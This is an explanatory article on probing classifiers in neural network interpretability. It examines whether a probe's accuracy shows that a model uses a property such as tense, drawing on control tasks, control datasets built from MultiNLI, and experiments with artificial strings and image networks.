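# Control datasets for probing: does a probe's accuracy show that a model uses what the probe finds?

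## What does a probe measure, and why was its accuracy taken to show what a model uses?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of an input, such as the tense of a sentence, from a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Activations result from training rather than design, and people learn very little by looking at them directly, so probing became a standard way to find out what information they hold. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place probing's heyday between 2016 and 2019 and credit it with a "rich catalogue of information that was present in model activations". They also warn that researchers must still think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information. The most disputed conclusion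 is that if a probe can predict a property, the network uses that property to do its task.

### One probe in detail

The best-known example comes from natural language inference, in which a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) presented MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 such pairs. The premises came from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. In one pair, labeled neutral, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is that the speaker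 enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy.

Tense seems relevant to this task. For example, "The bridge collapsed" does not entail "The bridge is collapsing" (an invented pair). Williams and colleagues also list tense among the phenomena that a model must handle.

In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained sentence encoders on about a million inference pairs from MultiNLI and an older corpus based on image captions. A sentence encoder is a network that turns a sentence of any length into one vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the sentence's representation. In training, the encoder produced one vector for the premise and one for the hypothesis, and a classifier used both to choose among the three answers.

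Then they froze the encoder's weights and ran new sentences from books through it. They trained a second classifier, the probe, to predict from the resulting vectors whether each sentence's main verb was in the past or the present tense. The probe was trained on 100,000 sentences and tested on 10,000, half of them past and half present. No verb form served as the main verb in both sets, so the probe could not succeed by learning that "walked" is a past form. With one of the encoders, a bidirectional LSTM (a network that reads a sentence word by word from both ends), the probe was right 86.7 percent of the time. Conneau and colleagues reasoned that such a success means the encoder is "storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates", where "embeddings" means representations.

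*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, introduces notation that makes the logic of these experiments easier to follow. The original model f maps an input x to an answer ŷ. It learns from an original dataset D_O, which pairs inputs with correct answers y. The model's representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to a predicted property ẑ. It learns from a probing dataset D_P, which pairs inputs with their true properties z. The result of the experiment is a performance measure, PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), usually an accuracy. In the tense case, f is the inference model, D_O is the million sentence pairs with their inference labels, g is the tense classifier, and D_P is the book sentences with their tense labels.

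The probe g is trained only after the training of f has ended, and D_P contains no inference labels. The part of f that turns two sentence vectors into an answer plays no role in the probing experiment. Deleting it, or replacing it with a rule that always answers "neutral", would not change the probe's accuracy. Belinkov writes that once the probe has been scored, "we have forgotten about the original task assigned to f". The accuracy alone therefore cannot show how f reaches its answer.

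The score measures a relation between the vectors and the property. In information theory terms, training g amounts to estimating the mutual information between the two, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the tense. This estimate depends on the choice of g, since a more flexible probe may extract information that a simpler one misses.

### Three claims that one score invites

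When a tense probe does well, people may draw any of three conclusions. The weakest is that tense is decodable, meaning that this probe predicts it from the representation better than chance. The second is that training on the main task, here inference, put the information there. The third is that the model uses tense, meaning that changing how the representation encodes tense would change the model's answers on the inference task.

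A probe's accuracy shows only that a property can be decoded from the representation. Suppose an encoder gives each sentence two numbers, the second of which is +1 for the past tense and −1 for the present, and the classifier on top multiplies that second number by zero. A probe would predict tense perfectly, but changing the number would never change the classifier's answer. Training on inference also may not have put tense into the vector, because the encoders of Conneau and colleagues took as input word vectors already trained on other text. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect leaked test questions, calls a negative result weak evidence that a property is absent, because a linear probe can miss a property that the representation encodes in some other form.

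Early work often went from showing that information could be decoded from a network to claiming that the network used it, without acknowledging that this was a further step. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained small recurrent networks to work out sums with nested brackets, one symbol at a time. They described two procedures that a network might follow. A recursive procedure works out each bracket separately and stores the intermediate results, while a cumulative one keeps a single running total. The network's internal state should therefore contain different values depending on which procedure it follows. Just after the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the recursive procedure holds −1, the value of the current bracket, and the cumulative procedure holds 6, the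 total so far.

They then trained linear probes to predict both sequences of values from the network's state. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the recursive results. They wrote that high accuracy indicates that the information is "indeed computed by the network". They also made a claim about how the network does its task, concluding that it succeeds by "following a strategy that roughly approximates the symbolic 'cumulative strategy'".

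Hupkes and colleagues carefully compared two rival hypotheses and reported where the one they favoured fitted badly. They also recognised the danger in one part of their method, where a complex probe on the network's gates, the components that regulate its memory, might pick up features "that are not actually used by the network". But their probes could not distinguish a running total that the network uses to compute its answer from one that can merely be decoded from its state.

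Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, reasoned in the same way about subject-verb agreement in a language model. They took a probe's success as evidence that the model is "in fact computing or keeping track of" the information, but they also went on to alter the model's internal states, which is a different kind of test.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes a growing body of work that relies on probes to "pinpoint the information models rely on". Vague wording made it easier to infer use from a probe's accuracy. "Keeping track of", for example, can mean either that a model contains some information or that it uses that information. Belinkov observes in his notes that words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" often appear in the probing literature without precise definitions. Researchers also usually probe for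 properties they already believe the main task requires, so a high score looks like confirmation that the model uses them.

An assumption about a task may also be wrong for the dataset used to represent it. In the MultiNLI development data, entailment is the right answer for about 35 percent of all pairs and for 37 percent of those that Williams and colleagues tagged as matching in tense. Knowing only that the tenses match would hardly help a model guess the label. Tense could still matter in combination with the words around it, but researchers would need to show that it helps predict these labels.

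### The earlier safeguards

By 2019, researchers had several baselines against which to compare a probe's raw accuracy. The simplest is the majority baseline, the accuracy of a rule that ignores the representation and always gives the most frequent label. In the balanced tense data this baseline is 50 percent, so the probe's 86.7 percent is well above it. If nine in ten sentences had been in the past tense, the baseline would have been 90 percent, and 86.7 percent would have been below it.

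A stricter baseline is a randomly initialised encoder, which has the same architecture as the trained encoder but keeps its random starting weights. Researchers train a new probe on its vectors and compare the two accuracies to see how much of the score depends on the encoder's training. Conneau and colleagues found that a probe for tense reached 89.2 percent on an untrained LSTM, more than on the one trained for inference, so the comparison doesn't support the claim that training on inference put the tense information there. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, likewise found that untrained networks were only a few points behind their best trained model at part-of-speech tagging when the probe had plenty of data.

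Even if the trained encoder clearly did better, this would show only that training as a whole made the property easier to decode, and training may do this to properties that the task does not require. Ravichander and colleagues object that such comparisons "fail to isolate the contribution of the training task".

Another worry concerns the probe. A flexible classifier with many labelled examples might learn the property from D_P on its own, with the representation serving merely to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags. For the control task they draw a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. The tags now have no linguistic content, so a probe can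 do well only by recognising each word and memorising its arbitrary tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

In an invented example with only two labels, noun and verb, a coin toss assigns a label to each word in the vocabulary, making "river" and "sing" verbs and "bread" and "carry" nouns. On 100 test words, a small probe gets 94 of the real labels and 58 of the coin-toss labels right, which gives a selectivity of 36 points. A larger probe gets 95 and 91 right, a selectivity of 4. Because the larger probe does almost as well on the coin-toss labels as on the real ones, much of its 95 could come from a memorised list. The small probe does only slightly better than chance on the coin-toss labels, so memorisation is a poor explanation of its 94, and information in the representation is a more likely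 one.

On vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a language model that gives each word a representation in its context, Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on true parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on true parts of speech, but the second could memorise far more. The linear probe was also slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), so the first layer's small lead may reflect how easily a probe can recognise individual words there.

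Belinkov points out that this control works better for properties of words than for properties of sentences. Words from the training data reappear in the test data with the same random labels, but whole sentences seldom reappear.

Variants of this control are still in regular use. *Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of word meaning across the layers of language models, shuffles each feature's values among the words and uses selectivity as its main measure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies control probes to two language models with seven and eight billion parameters. One of its controls shuffles success labels among hidden states from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so a probe can learn only each position's success rate from the shuffled labels.

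All these controls leave the trained model unchanged. They can show that a probe's accuracy reflects the representation rather than the probe's own learning, but not that the model needs the information the probe finds. For example, a highly selective probe could decode tense from the two-number encoder described above, whose answers never depend on tense. Investigating whether a model needs a property requires changing the data the model learns from. Ravichander and colleagues do this with a control dataset, a version of the main task's data in which every example has the same value of the probed property, such as one where every sentence is in the past tense. A control task, despite the similar name, changes what the probe is trained to predict and leaves the model's training data unchanged.

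| | Control task | Control dataset |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher changes | the probe's labels, in D_P | the model's training data, D_O |
| The model f | the same model as before | a new model, trained on the changed data |
| The labels that the probe learns | random | real |
| The question | How well can this probe do by memorising? | Is the property decodable even when it could not help with the main task? |

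If every premise and hypothesis in a dataset is in the past tense, tense cannot help a model tell entailment from contradiction. If a probe's accuracy showed what a model uses, a probe for tense should be less accurate on a model trained on that dataset.

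## How is a control dataset built, and what did probes find in models trained on one?

Ravichander and colleagues tested this prediction on three properties: the tense of the main verb, the number of the subject (singular or plural) and the number of the direct object. They took all three from the probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues, so they could reuse the probing data and needed to change only the data for the main task.

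### From MultiNLI to a control dataset

The first step is to choose a property that depends on the input but not on the answer to the main task. Tense qualifies, because a reader can tell the tense of a sentence without knowing what it implies. Whether the two sentences conflict would not qualify, because holding that constant would largely fix the answer too. Ravichander and colleagues also require that every example in the training and test sets have the same value of the property, and that the training set remain large enough to train a neural network.

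Next, a parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence) labels every premise and hypothesis. For tense, Ravichander and colleagues counted a main verb as past if the parser tagged it as a simple past form or a past participle, and as present if it had a present or "-ing" form. They then kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were past, which removed every pair in which a difference between the main verbs' tenses could decide the answer. To take two invented examples, they would keep the pair "The committee rejected the plan" and "The committee approved the plan" but remove the pair "The bridge collapsed" and "The bridge is collapsing".

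For each property, they chose the value that left the most training pairs, which were past tense, singular subjects and singular objects. They could equally have kept the pairs in the present tense.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Share of MultiNLI's training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 392,702 | 100% | 20,000 |
| Past tense | 69,652 | 17.7% | 1,678 |
| Singular subject | 102,452 | 26.1% | 2,584 |
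| Singular object | 43,178 | 11.0% | 1,060 |

Belinkov writes D_O,z for such a dataset, meaning the original dataset D_O with the property z held constant. Ravichander and colleagues justify the design with a short piece of probability. Let T be the answer to the main task and L the property. If L has the same value in every example, learning its value tells a model nothing new, so

P(T | L) = P(T)

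Holding tense constant is a stronger control than balancing the data so that each tense occurs equally often with each answer. In balanced data, tense alone would not predict the answer, but it could still help in combination with other words. For example, matching tenses might make entailment more likely in sentences about events and contradiction more likely in sentences about habits, and the two effects could cancel out. A constant tense cannot help even in combination with other information, because P(T | L, W) = P(T | W) for any other feature W of the input.

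### The models and the probe

A model trained on a control dataset has far fewer training examples than one trained on all of MultiNLI, and the amount of training data can affect a probe's accuracy. For one encoder, the probe for subject number scored 81.52 percent when the model was trained on 102,452 ordinary pairs and 71.82 percent when it was trained on the full dataset. Ravichander and colleagues therefore compared each controlled model (PT, for "partitioned"), trained on a control dataset, with a downsampled model (DS), trained on a sample of the ordinary data of the same size.

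They repeated the comparison with four encoders. The simplest, CBOW (continuous bag of words), adds up a sentence's word vectors and ignores their order. The other three are bidirectional LSTMs, which compute a vector at every word and differ in how they reduce these to one sentence vector. BiLSTM-Last takes the final vector, BiLSTM-Avg takes the average, and BiLSTM-Max takes the largest value in each dimension. All four start from GloVe embeddings, which are word vectors already trained on other text. The inference classifier receives the two sentence vectors along with their element-wise product and difference.

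Ravichander and colleagues then probed each frozen encoder with a classifier that had one hidden layer of 200 units. The DS and PT models received the same book sentences from Conneau and colleagues, so a PT model trained on past-tense pairs also had to encode present-tense sentences. As in the tense data, no target word in the subject and object number data appears in both the training and the test sentences, which guards against memorisation.

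### Similar accuracy with and without the property

The probe's accuracy hardly fell on the PT models. If tense were decodable only because the main task required it, accuracy should have fallen to about 50 percent, which is chance for all three properties.

| Probe accuracy (%) | Tense, DS | Tense, PT | Subject, DS | Subject, PT | Object, DS | Object, PT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 82.36 | 82.20 | 76.55 | 75.69 | 75.49 | 74.38 |
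| BiLSTM-Avg | 82.93 | 82.79 | 79.53 | 78.81 | 76.11 | 75.48 |
| BiLSTM-Max | 81.14 | 81.04 | 78.56 | 79.51 | 74.79 | 72.44 |
| BiLSTM-Last | 80.43 | 78.44 | 81.52 | 78.90 | 72.65 | 72.82 |

With BiLSTM-Last, for example, the probe for tense scored 80.43 percent on the DS model and 78.44 percent on the PT model. The largest of the twelve gaps, 2.62 points, was for subject number with the same encoder. Across all twelve comparisons, probes averaged 28.5 points above chance on the DS models and 27.7 on the PT models.

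The difference is small but may not be zero. The DS model is ahead in ten of the twelve comparisons. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, the DS model would be ahead in ten or more only about 2 percent of the time. But the comparisons share training data, word vectors and probing sentences, so they aren't independent, and this figure exaggerates the evidence for a real gap.

Ravichander and colleagues report one accuracy per model, with no repeated runs or error bars. The uncertainty from the choice of test sentences is easy to estimate. For an accuracy near 80 percent on 10,000 test sentences, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 points, and for the difference between two such accuracies it is roughly 0.6 points. Training the same encoder again from a different random start could add more variation, but we can't tell how much without repeated runs. Half of the gaps are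 under 0.8 points, so they mean little on their own. The accuracies with and without the property are similar, but the experiment can't establish that they are the same.

The probe's accuracy would be less interesting if the PT models had failed to learn inference, so Ravichander and colleagues also report accuracy on the main task, measured on development pairs filtered in the same way as the control datasets. The property is constant across these pairs, so it can't help either model. With BiLSTM-Last on past-tense pairs, the DS model answered 61.08 percent correctly and the PT model 63.89 percent, while always giving the most frequent answer would score 37.90 percent. The PT models were ahead in eleven of the twelve comparisons, by 1.9 points on average, perhaps because their training pairs were more like the test pairs. The PT models had clearly learned the task without help from the property,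 but the probe could still decode it.

### Was the property really constant?

The control depends on the accuracy of the parser's labels. When Ravichander and colleagues applied their labelling procedure to the probing data, the results matched the original labels for 89.37 percent of sentences on tense, 87.77 percent on subject number and 88.19 percent on object number. Some "past-tense" pairs therefore probably contain a sentence in the present. If every disagreement were an error in the new labels, and errors in the premise and the hypothesis were independent, about 20 percent of the pairs in the past-tense dataset would contain at least one wrongly labelled sentence (1 − 0.8937²).

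The true share could be lower or higher, because the original labels also came from a parser. When one of Conneau's co-authors checked 200 test sentences for each task by hand, only 85 percent of the tense labels, 88 percent of the subject labels and 86.5 percent of the object labels were correct. Some disagreements must therefore be mistakes in the original labels, while mistakes common to both sets don't show up as disagreements. The rule for tense may let in more exceptions, since taken literally it counts "The bridge is inspected every year" as past because "inspected" is a past participle.

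Even perfect labels would control the tense or number of only one word in each sentence, and a probe can use the others. "The engineer said that the bridge is safe" has a past main verb followed by a present verb, and a sentence with a singular subject can be full of plural nouns. Conneau and colleagues found that the main verb's tense was also the majority tense of the whole sentence in 95.2 percent of their test sentences. The corresponding figures were 75.9 percent for subject number and 78.7 percent for object number. A simple non-neural classifier that saw only which words a sentence contained reached 77.7 percent on tense. A probe for subject number may therefore partly detect whether a sentence's nouns are mostly singular or plural, which still varies in the singular-subject dataset and could matter for inference there.

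Because of these leaks, we can be less sure for number than for tense that the main task did not require the property. But the leaks explain the similar accuracies poorly. If leftover variation in the other words were keeping the property decodable, the gap between DS and PT should be widest for tense, where the other words vary least independently of the main verb. The average gap is smallest for tense, at 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for subject number and 1.0 for object number, although with so few models this ordering could be chance. Better evidence comes from a second experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, which used artificial strings of letters that need no parser. The probe could still detect a letter that had been irrelevant to the main task.

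### Did the encoder have any reason to discard tense?

A more serious objection is that tense might survive in a PT model simply because nothing removed it. Training changes an encoder's weights to reduce its errors on the main task. If tense never varies in the training data, neither confusing past with present nor keeping them apart causes an error. The GloVe vectors for "walks" and "walked" differ before training begins, and training on past-tense pairs creates no particular pressure to make them more alike. An ordinary model trained on both tenses might learn to discard the difference if it didn't help with the task. A probe's success on an ordinary model would then be better evidence that the task required tense.

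Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested what happens to irrelevant features that do vary during training. They generated images of shapes with different textures and colours and trained image-recognition networks to classify them by one of these three features, while the other two varied independently of the right answer. A network trained to recognise shapes, for instance, was shown each shape in many colours, so colour did not help identify the shape. They validated this network on images in which at least one irrelevant feature had values absent from the training set.

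Hermann and Lampinen then trained linear probes on the frozen networks and compared the results with those from untrained networks. The feature that the task required became easier to decode, unless the probe's accuracy was already at its ceiling. The irrelevant features became harder to decode, but the probe's accuracy on them stayed above chance, which was 14.3 percent because each feature had seven possible values. They averaged the results over five splits of the data into training and validation sets and reported 95 percent confidence intervals.

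The objection is therefore partly right. When an irrelevant feature varies during training, a network can learn to suppress it. A control dataset removes that variation, so the PT models may retain more of the property than they would if it had varied but been irrelevant to the task. But these image networks only partly suppressed irrelevant features, so a probe can succeed even when a network has had reason to ignore a feature. In one version of the experiment with artificial strings, the irrelevant letter also varied during training, and the probe still detected it well above chance.

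The tense information that the probe finds in both the DS and the PT models may just come from the GloVe vectors, so Ravichander and colleagues repeated the comparison with randomly initialised word vectors. The probe's accuracy was much lower for both, but it was still above chance, and the difference between the two kinds of model remained small.

### What follows for ordinary models

The experiment does not establish whether the DS model uses tense. DS and PT are separate networks, so tense could affect the answers of one and not the other even if their probe accuracies are similar. The experiment also does not establish that the ordinary task requires tense. The counts in the MultiNLI development data suggest that matching tenses alone hardly help to predict the label there. If tense is of little use in the ordinary data as well, DS and PT were both trained on tasks that did not need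 it, and similar probe accuracies are unsurprising. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable list of what a real dataset requires, but their main argument doesn't depend on one. The PT results alone provide the counterexample, because the probe decoded a property that the main task could not have required, except through leaks in the control.

Ravichander and colleagues also used older encoders and left transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to later work. One counterexample is enough to refute a general rule whatever the architecture, but the gap between DS and PT might be larger or smaller in a transformer. The same kind of dataset can be used with transformers. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, fine-tuned the transformer RoBERTa on subsets of data in which a chosen property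 had a single value, though their purpose was to test methods for removing information from representations.

"The task" is also harder to define for transformers such as RoBERTa. RoBERTa first learns to predict missing words in a huge collection of text, then trains on inference. Tense is useful for predicting a missing verb. A control dataset for inference does not change this earlier training, and holding tense constant in the earlier training would mean filtering the whole collection of text.

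Ravichander and colleagues use the term "incidental encoding" for cases where a model encodes a decodable property that the main task does not require. Later researchers have cited their result mainly to show that this can happen. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that models can encode linguistic properties their training task does not need. The result means that decoding a property with a probe does not establish that the main task required it. It also does not show that models ignore what probes find.

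It doesn't even follow that the PT models ignore tense. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model decides between two answers by computing a score

s = m + w·t + b

where m summarises everything relevant to the answer, t is +1 for the past tense and −1 for the present, and w and b are weights that the model learns. In past-tense data t is always +1, so the score is m + (w + b), and the training examples can determine only the sum of w and b. A model with w = 0 and b = 2 gives exactly the same answers on all of them as a model with w = 1 and b = 1. On a present-tense example the first model's score is still m + 2, while the second model's score drops to m.

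The second model uses tense, although its training never required it to. Ordinary gradient descent would favour this outcome, because when t is always +1, each step changes w and b by the same amount, so if both start at zero they stay equal. Ravichander and colleagues report the PT models' accuracy on the main task only for pairs with the constant value, so their results do not show whether those models' answers would change with tense.

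## Why is information that the task does not need still there?

When a model is trained only on past-tense pairs, the tense information in it probably comes from the GloVe word vectors it started from. These vectors summarise which words occur near each other in a large collection of text. Past-tense verbs tend to have similar neighbours, so their vectors have something in common before any training on inference.

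### What the word vectors contribute

Ravichander and colleagues trained their four encoders on all of MultiNLI, once starting from GloVe vectors and once from random ones, and let training adjust the vectors both times. Starting from random vectors instead of GloVe lowered the probe's accuracy on tense from 83.74 to 60.14 percent for CBOW and from 74.61 to 62.96 percent for BiLSTM-Last. They then used random vectors to repeat the comparison between downsampled (DS) and controlled (PT) models. The table gives averages over the four encoders.

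| Average probe accuracy (%) | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors, all of MultiNLI | 79.8 | 74.8 | 71.4 |
| Random vectors, all of MultiNLI | 61.8 | 67.9 | 63.2 |
| Random vectors, DS | 62.5 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| Random vectors, PT | 62.2 | 68.9 | 63.5 |

With GloVe vectors, the tense probe scored about 30 points above chance, and it lost 18 of those points when random vectors replaced GloVe. The subject number probe lost 7 of 25 points and the object number probe 8 of 21. Tense probably loses the most because these encoders look up one vector for each whole word, so they have no access to endings such as "-ed". The test sentences also contain main verbs that the probe was not trained on, and random vectors do not make those verbs similar to the ones it was trained on. Subject number, however, also affects other frequent words, such as "is" and "are", which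 can occur in both training and test sentences.

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that probing a model built on GloVe mixes the results of two tasks, inference and whatever the word vectors were trained to do. But the encoders with random vectors were also five to seven points worse at inference, so part of the fall in probing accuracy could come from a poorer encoder.

The word vectors cannot be the whole explanation, since every accuracy is still above 60 percent with random vectors. The accuracy that remains also doesn't depend on whether the property could help with inference. The DS model has the higher accuracy in seven of the twelve comparisons and the PT model in five, and the average gap is about a quarter of a point. With GloVe, the DS model had the higher accuracy in ten.

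The encoder may not have needed to learn anything about tense to produce this remaining accuracy. Random vectors still distinguish one word from another, and Conneau and colleagues showed with a word-based classifier that knowing only which words a sentence contains is enough to predict its tense fairly well. A probe can therefore do better than chance if the encoder keeps some information about which words were in the sentence.

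### A letter that never mattered

It is hard to be sure that a property of real sentences is useless for the task, so Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial version of inference. The premise and the hypothesis are strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long, and the premise "entails" the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter. For example, "abb" entails "aba" but not "bab". They then inserted the letter c into some strings, always after the first letter, and later probed for whether a string contained c. The correct answer never depends on c, but c can be related to the answer in four ways. The strings in the table are invented.

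| Scheme | Strings that receive a c | "abb", "aba" (entailed) | "abb", "bab" (not entailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | a random half of all strings | abcb, aba | abb, bcab |
| Uncorrelated | premises that begin with a | abcb, aba | abcb, bab |
| Partial | all strings that begin with a | abcb, acba | abcb, bab |
| Full | both strings of every entailed pair | abcb, acba | abb, bab |

"Noise" simulates a property scattered through the data at random. In "uncorrelated", c is associated with another property of the input, the premise's first letter, but doesn't predict the answer by itself. "Partial" is meant to simulate a property that explains some of the answers, and "full" a shortcut that explains all of them.

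The noise scheme is the only one in which c is useless even when combined with other information. In the uncorrelated scheme, a model could check the premise for a c instead of reading its first letter, then compare the result with the hypothesis. In the partial scheme, a string contains a c exactly when it begins with the letter a, so a model could answer every question by checking whether both strings have a c or neither does.

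In the noise scheme, a BiLSTM trained on 20,000 pairs answered every development question correctly, and a probe detected c with 90.3 percent accuracy, compared with 50.2 percent for always giving the more common answer. The probe reached 93.6 percent in the uncorrelated scheme, 91.1 percent in the partial one and 100 percent in the full one. The noise result matters most for incidental encoding because training included strings both with and without c. A network that confused c with the first letter would have made errors, so training had some opportunity to suppress information about c.

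Training may have put only weak pressure on the encoder to discard information about c. The final classifier can answer correctly by ignoring the directions of the vector that encode c, and once its answers are correct, there is almost no error left to change the encoder. The task requires the encoder to record only whether a string begins with a or b, which leaves most of a 200-number vector free.

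Experiments with encoder size support this explanation. Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders with 10 to 600 units. Accuracy on the main task stayed the same, but the probe did worse on the smaller encoders, which had less spare capacity. Varying the probe from 10 to 1,000 units, with one or two layers, had no such consistent effect. Even the small probes detected c well above chance, so the result did not require a powerful probe.

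Ravichander and colleagues also tried to remove information about c from the representation by adversarial training. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict from the representation whether a string contains a c. The adversary's weights change to improve its predictions, while the encoder's weights change to make them worse. A number λ sets how strongly the encoder is trained against the adversary, and λ = 0 turns this off. After training, they froze the encoder and tested it with a new probe.

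| Probe accuracy on c (%) | Without an adversary | Range over six values of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 90.3 | 94.5 to 100 |
| Uncorrelated | 93.6 | 62.3 to 99.98 |
| Partial | 91.1 | 68.8 to 100 |
| Full | 100 | 87.0 to 98.7 |

In the noise scheme, c was easier to detect after adversarial training at every strength tested. The adversary was right only 39 to 49 percent of the time. But a classifier that is right 39 percent of the time would be right 61 percent of the time if its answers were reversed, so the adversary's low accuracy does not show that the information was gone. The encoder had learned to make one particular adversary fail, but a new probe could still find c.

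The results for the other schemes vary erratically as λ rises. In the uncorrelated scheme, for example, the new probe scored 62.3 percent at λ = 0.5 and 99.1 percent at λ = 1.5. Changing the adversary's size sometimes helped, but no size worked best in every scheme. Accuracy on the main task stayed at 98 percent or above throughout, but this does not show that the model did not need c, because the adversary had not removed it.

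### What a network holds before training

The experiment with strings doesn't show whether training added c to the representation or merely failed to remove it, because Ravichander and colleagues report no probe accuracy for an untrained encoder on this task. Hermann and Lampinen compared trained and untrained networks on images. Besides their pictures of coloured, textured shapes, they used pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. They trained linear probes on untrained versions of two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, with random weights.

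Probes could decode some information about every feature from both networks before training. A probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer (the last layer that detects local patterns across the image) identified the large letter and the small letter each with more than 60 percent accuracy, compared with 4.3 percent by chance. On ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25 percent. For the coloured shapes, probes decoded colour perfectly from both networks, shape less accurately and texture least accurately.

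Random weights scramble an image, but different images generally still produce different activations, and a probe can learn to undo some of the scrambling. Training only partly suppressed the irrelevant features, so this kind of incidental encoding is information from the input that training has not fully removed.

Another experiment by Hermann and Lampinen suggests that properties survive best when they are easy to read from the input. They gave a small network 32 binary inputs. Half carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract, and half carried a hard one, which required combining inputs nonlinearly. Even when a feature did not predict the answer, a probe could recover a single input belonging to it with about 80 percent accuracy. But probes could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was relying on it, and more flexible probes hardly did better. Raw inputs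 can survive in a representation without training, but a complicated function of them becomes easy to decode only if something makes the network compute it. A probe's success is therefore weaker evidence that a model uses a property when that property is easy to read from the input, as tense is when the input vectors come from GloVe.

The BiLSTM results suggest that training on inference also removes some irrelevant information. Ravichander and colleagues report figures for GloVe-based models trained on samples of MultiNLI and on all of it, though they do not compare the two themselves. With more training data, the probe's accuracy was lower in all nine comparisons between BiLSTMs, including the one for subject number already mentioned, by 4.4 points on average. For CBOW, which only adds up word vectors, accuracy rose by about half a point on average. For BiLSTMs with random vectors, it fell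 by only one point on average, perhaps because they held less of this information to begin with. These are single runs, but they agree with what Hermann and Lampinen found, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a property is decodable because inference training put it there.

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, these models preserve their input, because any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token. Random starting weights have zero probability of giving two prompts the same vector, and ordinary training by gradient descent doesn't move the weights to values that would. The paper also reports comparing about five billion pairs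 of prompts on each of several language models and finding no two prompts with the same vector.

The last vector therefore determines the whole prompt, including the tense of every verb in it. In the information-theoretic sense, it contains all the text's information about tense, whatever the model was trained to do. The theorem doesn't establish how hard that information is to extract. Two vectors may differ only slightly, and a small probe trained on a limited number of examples may not be able to use the difference. Since information about an unneeded property is guaranteed to be present in these models, what needs explaining is why it is easy to decode.

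### A probe that found nothing

An experiment by Kumar and colleagues seems to contradict this. They reduced MultiNLI's labels to contradiction and non-contradiction, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on a control dataset for negation, which had no examples with negation words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing". They then trained a probe to predict whether a hypothesis contained a negation word, using several probing datasets that differed in κ, the share of examples in which negation and contradiction were both present or both absent. At κ = 0.5 the two were unrelated, and the probe scored about 50 percent, which is chance. Kumar and colleagues took this as correctly showing that the representation did not contain negation.

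The probe did better at higher values of κ, although the model was the same. If negation and contradiction agree in 80 percent of the examples, a probe that detects only contradiction will be right about negation up to 80 percent of the time. In some apparent cases of incidental encoding, the probe may therefore have found a different property that the task does need. This probably does not explain the results on tense, because those probes read single sentences from books, which have no premise to contradict.

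The chance-level score at κ = 0.5 could have several causes, including which layer was probed. Kumar and colleagues probed RoBERTa's pooled output, a single vector for the whole pair that goes straight into the final classifier. Ravichander and colleagues probed each sentence's vector before the model had combined the two and passed them through another layer. In the image networks, irrelevant features became harder to decode in later layers, so we would expect the pooled output to contain the least unneeded information.

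The probe may also have been too weak. It was linear, and in their experiments on removing information, Kumar and colleagues trained such probes on RoBERTa for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001. They drew 10,000 examples and trained on 80 percent of them in batches of 32, or about 250 updates. If this probe was trained with the same settings and an optimiser like Adam, whose steps are roughly as large as the learning rate, each of its weights could move by only about 0.0025. That might be enough to find a property that dominates the vector, such as the model's own answer, but not one that affects the vector less.

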